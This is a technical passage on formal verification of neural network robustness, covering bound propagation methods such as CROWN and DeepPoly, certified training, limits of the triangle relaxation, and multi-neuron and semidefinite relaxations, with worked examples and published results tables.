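Linear programs have a property called duality, which lets a verifier obtain a valid bound without finding the optimum. At every point that the triangles allow, a1 − z1/2 − 1 is zero or negative. Adding a nonnegative multiple of this expression to the margin can therefore only lower it. With the same multiple λ for both ReLUs,

m ≥ c − a1 − a2 + λ(a1 − z1/2 − 1) + λ(a2 − z2/2 − 1) = c − 2λ − (1 − λ)(a1 + a2) − λ·x1.

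For λ between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is smallest when a1 and a2 are at most 2 and x1 is at most 1, which gives

m ≥ c − 4 + λ.

At λ = 0 this is the interval bound, c − 4. At λ = 0.5 it is c − 3.5, and at λ = 1 it is the triangle bound, c − 3. Every value of λ gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, the dual of the original, and the two have the same optimal value.

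Wong and Kolter showed that the dual for a ReLU network is itself a network that runs from output to input with the same weights, much like backpropagation. A stably active ReLU passes its value back unchanged, a stably inactive one passes back zero, and an unstable one multiplies the value by a slope. These slopes are the only free choice, and Wong and Kolter set each to u/(u − l). One backward pass then gives a guaranteed bound on the margin.

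### Working backwards through the layers

CROWN, the method in Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly, the method in Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, reach similar bounds by direct substitution. To bound a margin from below, the verifier proceeds as follows:

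1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Where the weight on a ReLU's output is negative, it replaces the output with the upper side of the triangle. Where the weight is positive, it uses a line below the graph, a ≥ αz, for some α between 0 and 1.
3. It writes each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collects the terms.
4. It repeats the last two steps until only pixels remain.

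The result is a linear function of the pixels, and its minimum over the perturbation region is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. On the small network, c − a1 − a2 becomes c − 2 − (z1 + z2)/2, and then c − 2 − x1. This equals c − 2 at the original input (0, 0), and subtracting 1 for the only remaining weight gives c − 3, the same bound as the linear program. The x2 terms cancel here, but interval arithmetic replaces each ReLU with a number before they can cancel.

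Singh and colleagues use these two ReLUs as the first layer of a deeper example. The next layer computes ReLU(a1 + a2) and ReLU(a1 − a2). The first class's score is their sum plus 1, and the second class's score is ReLU(a1 − a2). Back-substitution puts the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges only show that the margin, the first score minus the second, is at least −1, which doesn't prove that the first class always scores higher. If the verifier subtracts the scores before bounding them, ReLU(a1 − a2) cancels and the margin is ReLU(a1 + a2) + 1, which is at least 1. This is why verifiers append a layer that outputs score differences.

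The lower side of the triangle has two parts, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, but the procedure keeps only one line. Keeping both would double the number of possible combinations with each substitution. Singh and colleagues point out that a sum of p ReLU outputs with positive weights would have 2^p lower constraints, more than a million for p = 20.

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, because a is at least 0 and at least z. CROWN and DeepPoly both set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, so α is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if u is smaller. When the two are equal, as in the small network, the areas are the same, and CROWN uses 1 while DeepPoly uses 0. This choice changes the lower bound on a1 − a2. With α = 0 the bound is −2, which is exact. With α = 1 it is −3, which is worse than the −2 that plain intervals give. A triangle is always at least as tight as an interval, but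 a verifier that keeps only one lower line can give a looser bound than intervals do.

For other functions, α = 1 is the better choice. ReLU(z) − z is never negative, and with z between −2 and 2, α = 1 gives the exact bound of 0 while α = 0 gives −2. The best slope therefore depends on the rest of the network, which an area rule does not account for. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, a step called α-CROWN. It can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. For fixed l and u, it can at best match the triangle linear program, whose limit is covered in the next section.

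Rounding errors affect bound propagation too. Singh and colleagues note that Fast-Lin, an earlier bound-propagation method, is unsound in floating-point arithmetic. They designed DeepPoly to account for rounding.

### Running time

Bounding the margin requires l and u for every ReLU, and each of these needs its own backward pass through the earlier layers. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total computation as proportional to m²n³. Running the network once on one image takes about mn² operations, so the bound takes roughly as much computation as mn runs, one per neuron. An interval bound takes about as much as two runs.

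CROWN was orders of magnitude faster on small networks than both Reluplex and a method that solved a linear program for every neuron. On a network with more than 10,000 neurons, it took about a minute on a single processor core. It searches for the largest ε it can certify, raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure. A formula for this ε is hard to find because the lines depend on l and u, which change with ε.

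Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, which always uses u/(u − l) as the lower slope. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 photographs, CROWN certified changes of up to 0.00169 per pixel on average in 17 seconds, and Fast-Lin certified up to 0.00134 in 9 seconds. The adjustable slope thus increased the certified change by 26% and took less than twice as long.

Neither radius is much use in practice. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. A change of 0.00169 is less than half a step, so the certified region contains no other image that such a file could store. The bounds also cover only one randomly chosen wrong class per image, and a guarantee against all nine could only be weaker. On a four-layer network for MNIST digits, the average radius was 0.00997, or about two and a half steps.

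### Sigmoid and max-pooling layers

Backward substitution works for any activation function that fits between two straight lines. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, curving upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. If l and u are both positive, the line joining the curve's endpoints lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. If both are negative, the joining line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it.

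When the range includes zero, CROWN's upper bound is a line from the left endpoint that is tangent to the curve at some positive z, and its lower bound is a line from the right endpoint that is tangent at some negative z. A binary search finds the tangent points. DeepPoly needs no search. It takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two endpoints and draws a line with that slope through each endpoint, the left one for the lower bound and the right one for the upper.

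For z between −2 and 2, DeepPoly's lines have a slope of 0.105 and lie 0.34 apart. CROWN's lines have a slope of 0.204 and lie 0.055 apart, about a sixth of the distance. Zhang and colleagues report that handling sigmoids and similar functions took only about 20% longer than handling ReLUs.

A max-pooling layer outputs the largest of several values c1, …, ck, usually from neighbouring positions in an image. Ehlers encloses the output d with

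d ≥ ci for every i, and c1 + … + ck ≥ d + (l1 + … + lk) − max li,

where li is the lower bound of ci. The second condition holds because d equals one of the values and each of the others is at least its own lower bound. It does not use upper bounds at all. Ehlers calls these the tightest possible linear constraints, but that can hold only if the upper bounds are unknown. A ReLU is the maximum of z and 0, and for this pair his condition gives a ≤ z − l. The triangle's upper side, u(z − l)/(u − l), is lower by a factor of u/(u − l).

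DeepPoly's version is simpler because it allows each variable only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. If the lower bound of one input exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, the output equals that input. Otherwise the output is at least the input with the highest lower bound and at most the highest upper bound. For example, if the first of two inputs is between 1 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 2, Ehlers's condition is d ≤ c1 + c2 and DeepPoly's is d ≤ 3. When the inputs are 1 and 0, Ehlers's condition gives the exact maximum, 1. When they are 3 and 2, it allows 5, while DeepPoly's gives the exact maximum, 3. A linear program can include both conditions.

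### Training against the bound

If a network is hard to verify, another option is to change the network rather than the verifier. Standard training minimises a loss that, with a single wrong class, equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin on the training image. Certified training replaces m with L, a guaranteed lower bound on the margin across the region. The new loss is therefore at least as large as the loss at the worst input an attack could find there.

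For the small network with c = 2.5, the standard loss is 0.08 at the original input and 0.47 at the worst input in the region. The triangle bound on this worst-case loss is 0.97 and the interval bound is 1.70, so training on either bound will keep changing the network even though it is already safe.

Suppose training can only scale the ReLU outputs by a factor v, so that the margin is 2.5 − v(a1 + a2). The triangle bound is then 2.5 − 3v, which is positive when v is below 0.83. With v = 0.8 the network is provably robust around (0, 0), but it misclassifies some inputs that the original network got right. For example, if (1.5, 0) belongs to the other class, whose score there is 3v against 2.5, scaling lowers that score from 3 to 2.4 and the new network gets the input wrong. The original network was already robust around (0, 0), so this accuracy was lost only because the bound is loose.

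Wong and Kolter used their dual bound to train networks on four tasks: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), HAR (recognising a person's activity from smartphone sensors) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). They compared these networks with ordinarily trained ones, measuring each network's error on unchanged inputs and computing a bound on its error under any attack within ε.

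| Task | ε | Error, ordinary training | Error, certified training | Proven limit on error under attack, ordinary | Proven limit, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 100% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 100% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 81.56% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 100% | 40.67% |

For SVHN, the paper's text gives the last figure as 42.09%. On three of the four tasks, the bound proved nothing about the ordinary network. The bound's looseness was only part of the reason, since a PGD attack fooled the ordinary MNIST network on 81.68% of images. The certified MNIST network is apparently the small one that Tjeng and colleagues searched exactly, since PGD's success rate was 4.11% for both. If so, its true robust error is 4.38%, and the relaxation's bound was 1.44 percentage points too high.

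The bound can also be used to screen inputs after training. If an adversary changes the network's prediction by altering an image by at most ε, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different predicted class, so no sound verifier can certify the altered image. Rejecting every input without a certificate catches all such attacks, but it also rejects some harmless inputs, as Wong and Kolter acknowledge.

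### Why loose bounds often train better

Training on plain intervals has often led to higher certified accuracy than training on tighter relaxations. This is surprising because looser bounds can restrict the network more. In the scaling example, proof with intervals requires v to be below 0.625 instead of 0.83, which lowers accuracy more. Wong and Kolter dismissed interval-style bounds as vacuous, and in 2019 Singh and colleagues expected their tighter bounds to improve the robustness of trained networks. The reasons intervals often do better are not fully settled, but several properties of the bounds probably contribute.

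Interval bounds are nearly useless on a network that was not trained for them. For a simple example without ReLUs, suppose each layer replaces (x1, x2) with (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Two layers give (2x1, 2x2), so inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic doubles the range at each layer and gives −4 to 4. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32 and the interval range is −1,024 to 1,024.

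The error comes entirely from cancellation between positive and negative weights, and training can remove it. If the second neuron computes x1 + x2/2 instead of x1 − x2, both neurons reach their maximum at the same input, (1, 1). The interval bound on the sum of their ReLUs is then 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, which is exact. Training on intervals pushes the weights towards such arrangements, so a bound that starts out vacuous can become fairly tight. This also restricts the functions the network can learn, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

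Tighter bounds can also be harder to minimise. Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small effects on the loss, but CROWN's rule for the lower slope switches abruptly between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of the lower bound on a1 − a2, suppose we add a small constant b to the input of the first ReLU. With b = −0.01, u is slightly smaller than −l, so the slope is 0 and the bound is −2. With b = 0, the slope is 1 and the bound falls to −3. The true minimum and the interval bound are −2 in both cases. Wong and Kolter's slope, u/(u − l), does not jump, but it is a ratio of two quantities that depend on all the earlier weights, and the backward pass multiplies such ratios layer after layer. An interval bound needs only sums, products, absolute values and the ReLU itself, so a gradient step is more likely to change the loss as expected.

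Interval bounds also take far less computation. A training program could compute thousands of them with the computation needed for one CROWN bound on a network with 10,000 neurons. It can use the savings to train larger networks or train for longer.

A network can be trained with a looser bound and then certified with a slower, tighter method. Interval training was still in use in the 2026 competition. One set of problems described by Ladner and colleagues includes both networks trained with interval bounds and ordinarily trained ones. A vision transformer in another set was trained mainly on PGD examples, with an interval-based loss added at a weight of 0.01.

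### The cost in accuracy now

For the same competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers with recent certified-training methods and checked each on 10,000 test images using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a seven-layer convolutional network classified 57.19% of the unchanged images correctly, and the verifier proved 35.49% of the images safe throughout the perturbation region. A wider version had similar results, 57.74% and 34.60%.

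Standard and certified accuracy have both risen considerably since Tjeng and colleagues verified their largest network, which reached about 27% and 22% at the same ε. Both are still low for practical use, since networks trained without a robustness requirement routinely exceed 90% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on ε. At ε = 2/255, the seven-layer network reached 83.54% accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which is harder because it has 200 classes, the figures at ε = 1/255 were 41.21% and 27.81%.

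Better verification would recover little of the loss at ε = 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on 134 of the 10,000 images. If it settled all the others, a perfect verifier could add at most 1.34 percentage points, raising the seven-layer network's verified accuracy to no more than 36.83%. The case-splitting methods described later could help more at ε = 2/255, where the verifier timed out on up to 14% of images, depending on the network.

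## The 22-CPU-year test of layer-by-layer relaxation

Wong and Kolter's bound is weaker than the best bound that triangles allow, because their method fixes the slopes in the backward pass instead of optimising them. It also computes each ReLU's input range this way, so errors in early layers loosen the triangles in later ones. Salman and colleagues solved the triangle relaxation exactly, both for the input ranges and for the final bound, to find out whether better solvers for this relaxation could ever close the gap between what verifiers prove and what attacks find.

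Salman and colleagues showed that Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method all fit a framework that replaces each nonlinear layer separately with a convex set. For ReLU networks, none of them can give a better bound than the exact solution of the triangle relaxation, so the test's result matters for all of them.

### Two linear programs for every neuron

The computation has two steps for each image:

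1. Going through the network layer by layer, minimise and maximise the input of every ReLU over the relaxed earlier layers. This gives the tightest l and u that triangles allow.
2. With these ranges, solve one linear program for each wrong class to bound the margin.

A network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs needs up to 400 linear programs for the ranges and nine for the margins. The programs within a layer are independent, so Salman and colleagues ran them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, equivalent to about eight days on 1,000 processors.

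Salman and colleagues compared the layer-by-layer relaxation's result with Wong and Kolter's bound, a PGD attack, and the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, which had a one-hour limit. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, and were trained normally, on PGD adversarial examples, or by certified training with Wong and Kolter's bound.

The table gives MNIST results for the network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The last two columns are upper bounds on the error under attack, so lower figures mean better proofs.

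| Training | ε | Error, unchanged images | Error found by PGD | Exact search | Triangle relaxation, solved exactly | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
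| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Solving the relaxation exactly improved the bound in every case, but a large gap remained for the first two kinds of training. At ε = 0.03, the PGD-trained network had a true error of at most 5.78%, while the best triangle bound was 10.04%. The exact solution removed 36% to 44% of the excess in Wong and Kolter's bound at this ε, but only 18% to 26% at ε = 0.1. This improvement is not negligible, but it took hundreds of linear programs per image and left most of the gap. Salman and colleagues call it insignificant.

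On the certified network at ε = 0.3, the exact solution removed 95% of the excess and came within 0.32 percentage points of the true error. The triangle relaxation can therefore be nearly exact on a network trained in a way that suits it. But that network also misclassified 39% of the unchanged images, so a tight bound on it has little practical value.

In another row, for a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, exact search proved an error of at most 30.81%, while the triangle relaxation could prove only 60.14%. Salman and colleagues list the network as PGD-trained, but its results match those of a 500-ReLU network that Tjeng and colleagues say was trained on a semidefinite-programming bound. If they are the same network, certified training improved only the kind of bound used in training.

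### Attacks at 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues bounded the distance to the nearest adversarial example, the largest ε at which none exists, for ten images from each dataset. PGD gives an upper bound on this distance, and each relaxation gives a lower bound, the largest ε at which it can still prove safety. They found both bounds by binary search.

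On MNIST, the PGD distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance for networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times for those with certified training. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times for all the networks. Neither solving only the last linear program exactly nor solving all of them exactly closed the gap. Networks with random weights gave similar results.

These ratios combine the looseness of the relaxation with any overestimate by PGD, since the true distance lies somewhere between the two limits. They also come from only ten images. On the two-input network with c = 1.5, the true distance is 0.75 and the triangle bound certifies 0.5, so the whole factor of 1.5 comes from the relaxation.

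### Why the dual meets the same limit

Wong and Kolter replaced the ReLUs with triangles, then applied duality to the relaxed problem. Dvijotham and colleagues had proposed applying duality to the original problem, which looks better because the ReLUs stay exact.

On the two-input network, let z1 and z2 vary freely between −2 and 2, and add a multiple μ of the equations that link them to x1 and x2:

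c − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + μ(z1 − x1 − x2) + μ(z2 − x1 + x2).

For any real input, the two added terms are zero, so the minimum of this expression cannot exceed the smallest margin. Collecting terms gives

c + [μ·z1 − ReLU(z1)] + [μ·z2 − ReLU(z2)] − 2μ·x1.

Now each part has its own variable, so a verifier can minimise the parts separately. Each bracket is smallest at one end of its variable's range, where it equals −2μ (at z = −2) or 2μ − 2 (at z = 2). With μ = 1/2, both values are −1, and the last term is at least −1, so the bound is c − 3, the same as the triangle bound. No other multipliers improve it, even if they differ between the two equations.

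Keeping the ReLU exact did not help because each bracket is a linear expression in z and a, minimised over the graph of one ReLU. A linear expression has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, and here that convex set is the triangle.

Salman and colleagues proved the general result in two parts. First, the best layer-by-layer relaxation and its dual give the same bound if the functions that enclose each activation have limited slope between l and u. Second, the dual of the original problem also gives this bound if no input of a nonlinear layer affects more than one output. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet this condition, as does max-pooling with windows that do not overlap. If the windows overlap, one input affects several outputs and the proof does not apply. Both results compare methods that use the same l and u, so a method with tighter ranges can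 still give a tighter bound.

### How two good triangles make a bad bound

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU's input z and output a. But relaxing two ReLUs separately with triangles allows a1 + a2 = 3 on the two-input network, where the true maximum is 2.

The relaxed solution is the input (1, 0), with z1 = z2 = 1 and a1 = a2 = 1.5. In the first triangle, the point (1, 1.5) is a mixture of two points on the ReLU's graph, with weight 3/4 on (2, 2) and 1/4 on (−2, 0). Those two points correspond to the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the second triangle, the mixture is the same, but its two points correspond to the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each ReLU reaches 1.5 by averaging over a different pair of inputs, and the relaxation does not require the pairs to match.

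Suppose instead that both ReLUs must use the same mixture of inputs. If the inputs average to (1, 0), every one of them must have x1 = 1, because x1 cannot be larger. On that edge, a1 = 1 + x2 and a2 = 1 − x2, so the sum is always 2.

A verifier can enforce this with one more constraint,

a1 + a2 ≤ 2.

The constraint holds for every real input because 2 is the true maximum. Adding it to the linear program gives an exact margin bound of c − 2, which proves that the network with c = 2.5 is safe.

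To find such a constraint, a verifier must first establish a joint bound on z1 and z2, here that z1 + z2, which equals 2·x1, is at most 2. If it has only the separate ranges from −2 to 2, it must allow for z1 = z2 = 2 and hence a1 + a2 = 4. Salman and colleagues proved that, given only separate ranges, the smallest convex set around a whole ReLU layer is just the combination of all its triangles.

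They list three sources of looseness. First, the relaxation treats a layer's inputs as if they varied independently when it encloses the activations. Second, it carries loose ranges from early layers into later ones. Third, it adds a little looseness at every unstable ReLU. Splitting ReLUs into cases, covered in the next section, addresses the third source. The methods below mainly address the first.

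### Constraints over several neurons

kPoly, published in 2019, and PRIMA, published in 2022, build joint constraints for groups of ReLUs in the same layer. The main difficulty is the number of groups. A layer with 100 unstable ReLUs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The number of constraints for each group also grows quickly. If each constraint may add, subtract or omit each ReLU, a group of two has four joint constraints, a group of three has 20, and a group of four has 72.

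Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, tested whether a few well-chosen groups of neurons would be enough. Their program runs DeepPoly first. If that fails, it scores the unstable neurons by how much fixing each one as active or inactive would narrow the output bounds, a rule adapted from methods for choosing which neuron to split. It then computes joint constraints for the two or three highest-scoring neurons in one layer. It tightens each constraint by computing the bound for every combination of active and inactive cases and keeping the weakest, which is valid for all of them.

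They added this step to the start of Marabou, an exact verifier, and compared three versions on 344 robustness queries. Each query had a time limit of just under four hours and ran on a machine with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

| Initial bounds | Queries solved (of 344) | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints on a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
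| Joint constraints on nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

More constraints tightened the bounds but left too little time for the rest of the search. Constraining only a few chosen neurons helped most on a network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. On this network, the program solved 98 of 100 queries with a few joint constraints, 33 with DeepPoly alone, and none with constraints on nearly all neurons.

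The results varied by network. On one that combined ReLUs with multiplications and a softmax, the slowest version solved all 36 queries and the selective version solved 29. The six networks are also small MNIST networks, and for four of them, the queries all used one image with different values of ε.

### Tighter inequalities for a single neuron

A constraint on one neuron can also be tighter than the triangle relaxation if it uses the neuron's individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the smallest convex set that contains all of a ReLU neuron's possible input-output pairs when each input has a known range.

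For the first ReLU of the small network, a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), this set adds two upper limits:

a1 ≤ 1 + x1 and a1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The second limit holds because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. The same reasoning gives a2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the second ReLU. Adding a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so this small network needs no joint constraint.

The triangle misses this because it depends only on z1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give z1 = 1, so the triangle allows a1 = 1.5 at both. The new inequalities allow 1.5 at (0.5, 0.5) but only 1 at (1, 0).

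In general, each input has a best value, which makes z as large as possible, and a worst value, which makes it as small as possible. Choose a set I of inputs and one further input h. Let z(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at their worst and all others at their best. If z(I) is at least zero but would become negative with h at its worst as well, then

a ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − worst_i) + z(I)·(x_h − worst_h)/(best_h − worst_h),

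where the sum runs over the inputs in I and w_i is the weight of input i.

There can be 1,260 such inequalities with 10 inputs and about 5 × 10^30 with 100. But a solver needs only the ones that its current solution violates, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a quick way to pick the most violated one. Their procedure sorts the inputs by how close the current solution puts each to its worst value, moves them to their worst values in that order, and stops when z would become negative.

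In the relaxed solution (1, 0) with a1 = 1.5, x1 is at its best value and x2 is halfway between its worst value of −1 and its best value of 1. The procedure starts with both inputs at their best values and moves x2 to its worst value first, which lowers z from 2 to 0. It stops there because moving x1 as well would make z negative. The resulting inequality, a1 ≤ 1 + x2, limits a1 to 1 when x2 = 0, which rules out 1.5.

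They built two verifiers on this. OptC2V starts from the triangle linear program, then adds the most violated inequality for each neuron in each of three rounds. FastC2V uses bound propagation. After a backward pass, it runs forward to recover a value for every neuron, replaces the upper lines that these values violate, and computes the bound again. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified. The last column counts the correctly classified images for which a PGD attack failed, which is an upper limit on how many images any verifier could verify.

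| Network | ε | DeepPoly | Triangle linear program | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 182 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 292 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
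| MNIST, larger convolutional | 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks. It took between 5 and 57 seconds per image, while the linear program took between 23 seconds and 47 minutes. Bound propagation with a different convex set can therefore verify more images than solving the triangle relaxation exactly, with less computation.

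OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle linear program and verified more images than kPoly on five networks. The kPoly counts come from its developers, who reported average times of 40 seconds to 8 minutes on their own hardware. Even OptC2V, the best method, left many images undecided. On the largest fully connected network, it could not prove safety for 383 of the 911 images on which the attack failed.

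### Semidefinite relaxation

Another way to link neurons is to write the ReLU with a product instead of two cases. The conditions

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a² = a·z

define it exactly, because the third holds only if a is 0 or equal to z. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used this form in 2018 to build a semidefinite relaxation. It introduces a new variable for every product of two variables, arranges these products in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that the products of real values always meet. In effect, the relaxation allows any mixture of points that satisfies the conditions on average, even if no point in the mixture satisfies them.

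On the two-input network, the worst such mixture has two equal parts. One has input (1, 1) and outputs a1 = 1.707 and a2 = 0.707, and the other has input (1, −1) and outputs a1 = 0.707 and a2 = 1.707. Neither part is a real state of the network, but a1² and a1·z1 both average 1.707 over the mixture, as do a2² and a2·z2. The outputs sum to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is the largest sum any permitted mixture can reach. With c = 2.5, the margin bound is about 0.09, so the semidefinite relaxation proves safety, whereas the triangle relaxation gives a bound of −0.5.

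The semidefinite bound is still not exact. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, reports an earlier proof that semidefinite relaxation is tight on a single-layer network, and that it is probably not tight on deeper ones. The small network has a gap of 0.41 despite having only one layer of ReLUs, so the proof must depend on further conditions. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound in some cases, such as a layer with a single neuron, and that it is unclear how to extend the semidefinite method to max-pooling.

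The main drawback of semidefinite relaxation is the amount of computation. The matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so 10,000 neurons give 100 million entries. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes full semidefinite methods as computationally impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. These methods are also too slow to compute l and u for every neuron, even though their bounds in deep networks depend on l and u being tight.

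Recent work takes linear bounds from semidefinite relaxation and uses them inside bound propagation. It has concentrated on a different perturbation region, the ball of images whose squared pixel changes sum to at most ρ². Box-shaped ranges fit a ball badly because, in n dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 28 times for an MNIST image.

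SDP-CROWN (Chiu and others, 2025) adds an ellipsoid to the ranges at each layer. The ellipsoid's axes must line up with the individual neurons, which works poorly when a layer's weights rotate and stretch the region. The 2026 version adds the image of the previous layer's region under the weights as a constraint. It replaces the large matrix condition with a stricter one that is simpler to check, which loses some tightness.

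| Network | Training | ρ | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN, 2025 | 2026 version | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | ordinary | 8/255 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | adversarial | 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

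The percentages are verified accuracy, and the last column is the upper limit set by PGD. The new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with about 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues describe ordinary bound propagation as highly effective when every pixel has its own limit ε, so semidefinite bounds may not help as much on the box-shaped regions used elsewhere as they did on ball-shaped regions.

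### Which functions a relaxation can handle exactly

One could also keep the relaxation and look for a different network that computes the same function, because a bound that is loose on one network may be exact on another. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions have a network that can be analysed precisely, meaning that the bounds equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

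The absolute value |x| shows why the relaxation matters. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, because it lets both ReLUs reach 1 at once. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLU outputs by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum. Mirman and colleagues had already proved that no ReLU network makes interval bounds exact for |x|.

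For continuous functions of one input made of straight pieces, the results are as follows.

| Relaxation | Functions for which an exactly analysable network exists |
|---|---|
| Intervals | all monotone functions, but not all convex ones |
| One upper and one lower line per ReLU | all monotone and all convex functions, others open |
| Triangles | all monotone and all convex functions, others open |
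| Joint constraints on a whole layer | all functions, with a single hidden layer |

Triangles and single lines cover the same classes in this table, but triangles allow far more networks. A convex function can be written as a straight line plus one ReLU for each bend, and each ReLU may open to the left or to the right. The triangle analysis is exact for every combination of directions, so a function with ten bends has 1,024 suitable networks of this form, compared with only one for single lines. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations might therefore reach better networks, if researchers can overcome the optimisation difficulties.

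With two inputs the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, the larger of x and y. Their proof that no finite ReLU network makes the triangle analysis exact for it works roughly like this:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many pieces, so somewhere on the line x = y there is a small neighbourhood where every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line.
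2. Inside this neighbourhood, one can replace the whole network with a linear function plus a single ReLU of x − y, without making the triangle bounds any looser.
3. The only such network that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y).
4. After shifting and rescaling the neighbourhood so that x and y run from 0 to 1, the triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is therefore (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

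The maximum of two numbers is convex, and it never decreases when either input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there. This makes the failure surprising.

This result does not apply to the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, although they also concern one neuron at a time. For ReLU(x − y) on the same box, they give a ≤ 1 − y, so y + a is at most 1, which is the exact bound. The bound is exact on every box, because the inequalities describe the smallest convex set containing all possible values of (x, y, a), and the output is a linear function of the three. Baader and colleagues classify these inequalities as a multi-neuron method because they consider several inputs jointly, but their theorem on joint constraints covers only functions of one input.

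The impossibility result also applies only to exact bounds. In 2020, Baader and other colleagues had proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. The maximum of x and y is one such function, and interval bounds are the crudest relaxation. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network is small or that training would find it.

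## Splitting and bounding again: α,β-CROWN on image classifiers

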